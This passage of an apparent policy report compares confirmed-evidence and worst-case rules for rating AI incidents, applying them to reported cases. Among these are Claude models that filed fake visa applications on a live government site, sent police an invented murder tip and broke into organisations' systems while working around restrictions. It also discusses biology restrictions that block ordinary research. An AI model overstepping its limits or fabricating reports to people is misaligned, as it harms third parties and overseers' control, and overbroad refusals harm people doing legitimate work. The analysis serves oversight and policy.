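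The immediate triggers were tested the least. The researchers describe only the espionage case as activating one, and espionage with a coding tool does not clearly fall under weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. The same team designed the criteria and applied them, knowing how each case had turned out. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with people from several organisations.

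The comparison with smallpox also makes the AI triggers look better than they are. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and because the disease no longer circulates, a single confirmed case is extraordinary. Chatbots, however, get questions about chemistry and biology all day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitor checks a billion conversations a day and wrongly flags one in ten million as help with a weapon. That error rate is very low, but it would still produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If there were five real cases a year, more than 99.9% of the alarms would be false. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but the review would take up time that the trigger was meant to save.

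The three triggers probably differ a lot in this respect. Theft of model weights is the closest to smallpox, because it is rare and an investigator can often establish whether it happened. Loss of control is the vaguest trigger. Agents overstep small restrictions quite often, so the US agencies had to add "significant" to their definition to exclude trivial cases, and someone still has to decide what is significant.

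Clearer wording would help. Gomez and Machado suggest that officials define measurable substitutes for vague legal tests before any incident occurs. American nuclear plants already tie each emergency class to instrument readings. The nuclear industry had decades of operating data when it chose those readings, but AI developers would have very little when choosing their measures.

### The dispute over near misses

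Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, think governments should consider at least making such reports possible, mainly because near misses are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An authority that hears only about harmful events can't learn from incidents until people get hurt, and then it has few cases to study.

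The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for a higher reporting threshold. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum accepts that near misses and early warning signs can matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels usually suit them better. It argues that if the law defines reportable incidents too broadly, officials will receive so many reports that they overlook the serious ones. It also argues that companies will say less to one another if an informal warning could create a legal duty to report, and that reports will be unreliable if the deadline is too short for a proper analysis.

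These positions differ less than they seem to, because Wei and Heim also warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system. They note that near-miss schemes are usually voluntary, although they could be mandatory, and that there is agreement in the literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who sees the reports. Wei and Heim have government agencies and other central bodies in mind. Under the forum's March 2025 agreement, the companies share information with one another, and the forum is still exploring how to share it with governments. The forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

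Experience in aviation and rail partly supports each side. The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots and controllers do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It had received more than two million reports by 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year since it began in 1975. A well-staffed office can evidently handle many minor reports, which weakens the forum's argument about volume. But when the US railways copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

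Companies evade mandatory rules too. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Some companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even though the thieves had also taken the key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A vague duty to report near misses would be much easier to evade, because a company can nearly always argue that nothing bad was going to happen.

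The forum's case is weakest where it groups near misses with false positives and anomalies as "lower-risk incidents", because this confuses the harm an event did with the harm it could have done. Moltbook's open database, for example, did little harm but could have done a great deal. A rule that sends every harmless event to a voluntary channel treats a narrowly averted catastrophe like a false alarm. A government could answer the objection about volume by requiring reports of a few specific kinds of near miss, such as an attempt to steal weights that failed only by luck, and leaving the rest voluntary.

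Companies' incentives also differ between the two channels. Gomez and colleagues observe that before any harm appears, the developer is usually the only one who can see that something has gone wrong, and also has the least reason to report it. Airline pilots who report a near miss get some protection from penalties. An AI developer that voluntarily reports one to a government currently gets bad publicity and awkward questions, while its competitors, who may have had the same near miss, get neither.

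## How the two rules would rate real AI events

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its Claude models acted on other people's websites during tests. None did much harm, but White House officials responded by announcing that such reports were now compulsory. Two of the incidents are documented well enough to rate under both rules. In one, mentioned earlier, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

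Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the behaviour but does not name the organisations. The visa dates come from Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), which quotes a State Department official. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) takes the dates of the tip from a police statement.

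| Stage | False police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Anthropic detected it | 28 September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the authority | 7 October | 8 October |
| Anthropic published its report | 9 October | 9 October |

### Ratings at each date

No authority has published a severity level for either event, so the ratings below are only illustrative. They use the five levels of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, numbered here from 1 (Negligible) to 5 (Catastrophic). This report assumes that level 2 means minor harm that is easy to put right, level 3 means serious harm to one person or a few, and level 4 means a death or lasting harm to many people. These three definitions are not MIT's.

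The tracker rates only harm that has happened. To apply the worst-case rule, the exercise therefore gives an event the level it would get if the worst plausible outcome had followed, ignoring outcomes with less than about a 1% chance.

| Date | What Anthropic knew | Confirmed-evidence rule | Worst-case rule | Fact that would move the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip, 18 July | Nothing | No rating | No rating | Somebody noticing |
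| Tip, 28 September | What the model wrote and where it sent it | 1 | 3 | Whether detectives had acted on it |
| Tip, 7 October | The same, until the police replied | 1 | 3 | The police department's own records |
| Tip, 9 October | Detectives never received it | 1 | 1 | Evidence that the records were wrong |
| Visas, May and August | Nothing | No rating | No rating | Somebody noticing |
| Visas, late September | What the model had entered in the forms | 1 | 2, or 3 if it used real people's details | Whose details they were, and whether officials had processed them |
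| Visas, 8 October | The same, until the department replied | 1 | 2 or 3, as before | The department's own records |
| Visas, 9 October | The department had processed none of them | 1 | 1 | Evidence that somebody had been affected after all |

In the tip, the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Rating it level 3 assumes that a detective might have questioned an innocent person, or that the tip might have given the victim's family false hope. A wrongful conviction would be level 4, but investigators would have had to build a case on a vague note from a witness who did not exist. The chance of that seems to be below 1%. A rater who ignored only outcomes below one in 1,000 might well choose level 4.

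The confirmed-evidence rule gave the correct final level from the start, though partly by luck. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic could not have known this on 28 September. The rule assigned level 1 both before Anthropic had asked and after it had asked and learned that nothing had happened.

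The worst-case rule would have overstated the harm for about eleven days, but it would have given Anthropic a reason to call the police immediately, since only police records could lower the severity level. Anthropic may have had good reasons for taking nine days to call, such as checking for related cases. Still, when someone else holds the missing fact, notifying them is also the quickest way to investigate.

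The severity of the visa applications depends mostly on the details on the forms. An applicant who lies on a US visa form can be barred from the country, so a real person whose name a model had used might have had trouble later. If the names were invented, the worst plausible result was some wasted staff time. Anthropic could presumably tell from its transcripts whether the names were real, but this is not clear from the public accounts. The White House task force told Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans" but did not identify any.

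### Rating the event or the behaviour

All these ratings treat each incident as a single event. But Anthropic thinks most of the behaviour it reported has a common cause, "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The visa applications fit this description well, but the police tip fits less well because the model's instructions had not forbidden submitting forms.

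A rater would consider what the behaviour could do on a different website or with a more sensitive form. A false report of a gunman at a real address could get somebody killed, which would be at least a level 4. A spam filter in Philadelphia would not lower that rating. Anthropic could lower it only by showing that the behaviour is rare or that its safeguards reliably stop it.

Outsiders cannot judge how rare such incidents are. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs affected. The missing share matters because 100 million runs would produce 100 improper forms if agents sent one in every million runs, but 100,000 if they sent one in every thousand.

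Anthropic treated the events and the behaviour differently. It described the real-world impact so far as minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Switching off access is a strong response to a level 1 event but a reasonable one to a behaviour that might reach level 4. Because it was also easy to reverse, even a low probability of serious harm was enough to justify it.

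Anthropic also made a comparison that neither rule covers. It called the October cases "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than earlier ones in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic had judged those earlier cases more serious than similar behaviour described in its past reports on new models, citing the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. A severity level for harm cannot record these judgements, because they are about how badly the models behaved, and that does not determine how much damage a model does.

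### Where the 81 days went

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the model sent the tip. Nobody at the company knew about it for the first 72 days, so a different rating rule could have shortened only the nine days between detection and notification, or about 11% of the total.

The detection delay cost more in the visa case. Nineteen of the 20 applications came in August, at least two months after the first.

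The choice of rule would have mattered only if an engineer had noticed the first application in May. One unprocessed form is a level 1 by confirmed harm, and a busy team could reasonably have recorded it and done nothing more. A worst-case rater would have had to consider that a model that had reached a government website once might do so again. Blocking the site during tests would have taken almost no effort and would probably have prevented the later applications.

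Rijo's account explains some of the delay. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. It later widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for cases as serious as the break-ins and, after finding none, for milder ones. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but reviewers find low-severity events last, partly because somebody judged in advance where severe ones were likely to be. If that judgement is wrong, a serious event in a supposedly safe category could go unnoticed for months. The review was still under way in October and had moved on to a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and to Anthropic's everyday use of Claude.

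Hoefer writes that the police tip involves at least three different time periods, and reporting rules usually cover only the last part of the delay. New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit both start when the developer learns of an incident. It isn't clear that either law would have covered the tip, but if both had, nine days would have met California's limit and missed New York's. Neither limit would have affected the first 72 days of the delay.

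The task force now wants companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and says it will not tolerate delayed notification. It has not said what the penalties would be. A strict deadline that starts at discovery could make things slightly worse, because a company can avoid triggering it by never reviewing its old transcripts. To shorten the delay before discovery, an authority would have to require the review itself, for example by setting a maximum time between a test and a check of its logs.

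### Capability thresholds

Developers also have to choose between the rules before any harm has occurred, when the evidence is about what a model can do. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stricter safeguards, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A developer can wait until tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or assume it has unless tests rule that out.

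Anthropic acted on the reasonable worst case when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for every earlier model. The relevant threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

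Anthropic's test report on Opus 4 lists ten biological evaluations, including long virology tasks and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. In one trial on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those using only the internet. This evidence was suggestive, but a written plan does not show that the person who wrote it could carry it out in a laboratory.

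OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treated the new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. That level is defined by the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

Both companies used a worst-case rule with limits. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level up, ASL-4, and did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. The ASL-3 safeguards were also fairly narrow, making model weights harder to steal and blocking a specific set of dangerous requests. A low threshold made sense because a false alarm would do little harm.

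Anthropic did not apply the same caution to every threshold. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) determined that Opus 4 had not crossed its ASL-4 threshold for AI research and development, which concerns models that could do or greatly speed up AI research. It wrote the report anyway, to practise the kind of argument that a later model would require. A developer can reasonably treat the same model differently under two thresholds if the evidence is much clearer for one. But it should explain how clear the evidence has to be, so that outsiders can tell whether it acted out of caution or convenience.

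On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy counts acceleration that is either observed or expected, and the company said its judgement was "based on what we expect from future models". This standard requires more confidence than the one it used for biology in 2025, because "we expect it" normally means that something is more likely than not, whereas "we cannot rule it out" may describe a 5% chance. The November decision looks precautionary because it came before the event, but it was closer to rating by the most likely outcome than to a worst-case rule.

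The filing also gives a reason to doubt the usual assumption that companies want low ratings. A prospective investor may read "our research is speeding up" as good news, even though the threshold exists because such a speed-up is dangerous.

### A trial with 153 novices

If developers keep applying the higher biology rating and later evidence keeps failing to support it, the rating will be inflated. The best available test is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

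Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

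This result is evidence against the more alarming expectations of 2025, and the trial tested models from the same period as the two precautionary ratings. If Opus 4 and its contemporaries had turned most novices into competent virologists, the trial would have shown it.

The result is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. Doubling a low completion rate may not matter much for an ordinary product, but it might for a weapon that could kill thousands.

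The people in the trial also differ from those the thresholds are meant to cover. Anthropic's threshold includes people with some technical training, who may benefit more from a model's advice than complete beginners do. An attacker could take longer than a summer, work with others or try repeatedly. But the trial may have been easier in one respect, because it gave its volunteers a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

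Even a clear negative result in 2026 would not show that the decisions of May and July 2025 were wrong, because the companies had to act before the trial was finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had put a 20% chance on Opus 4 having crossed the threshold, and that a result like this one is a third as likely if the model had crossed it as if it had not. The chance then falls to about 8%, which is above the 2% threshold worked out earlier, so the precaution would still be justified after the trial. The result would have to be about a twelfth as likely, rather than a third, to bring the chance down to 2%.

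A developer who chose other numbers could reach the opposite conclusion, so it would help if developers published theirs. Neither company gave a probability with its decision in 2025. Without one, nobody can say how much the trial should have changed a company's mind, or what result would have persuaded it to lower the rating.

Two precautionary ratings are also too few to show inflation. The growth of Anthropic's biology safeguards since then deserves more attention. According to an Anthropic report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, the safeguards on earlier models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known bioweapons. For today's models, Anthropic says, the evidence "is no longer certain", so newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biology questions that could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

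The trial does not contradict this, because results from novices in 2025 tell us little about what a stronger model could do for a trained scientist. But the wider restrictions do more harm than the old ones, because many of the people they block are doing ordinary research. "We cannot rule it out" was probably enough to justify a narrow filter, but it is a weaker argument for a broad one.

### Acceleration and the opposite error

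The evidence on AI-accelerated research suggests the rating was too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

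METR's estimate is limited because AI handles well-specified tasks best, and progress on them may not mean that research as a whole is moving twice as fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. But METR saw the data and has less reason than Anthropic to bias the answer.

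A late rating is especially risky here because the faster AI progress becomes, the sooner a rating of its speed goes out of date. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month gap contains as much progress as a year used to. Writing the report adds to the delay. The 2025 pilot used evidence up to 20 August and was not final until 26 October, 67 days later. A developer that counts only the acceleration it has already demonstrated will tend to rate it too low whenever the pace is rising, even if every figure in its report is correct. METR's finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a report can also understate acceleration because of poor measurement or optimism.

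Anthropic has raised one of its own risk ratings for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company discovered that its bioweapon filters had been missing from platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Its first risk report, in February 2026, had not considered those platforms. A later report changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

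Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the rating, and said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. A strict confirmed-evidence rule would not have changed the rating, because nobody had found any harm. A worst-case rule also would not have revealed the gap in February, because nobody writing the report knew there was anything on those platforms to consider.
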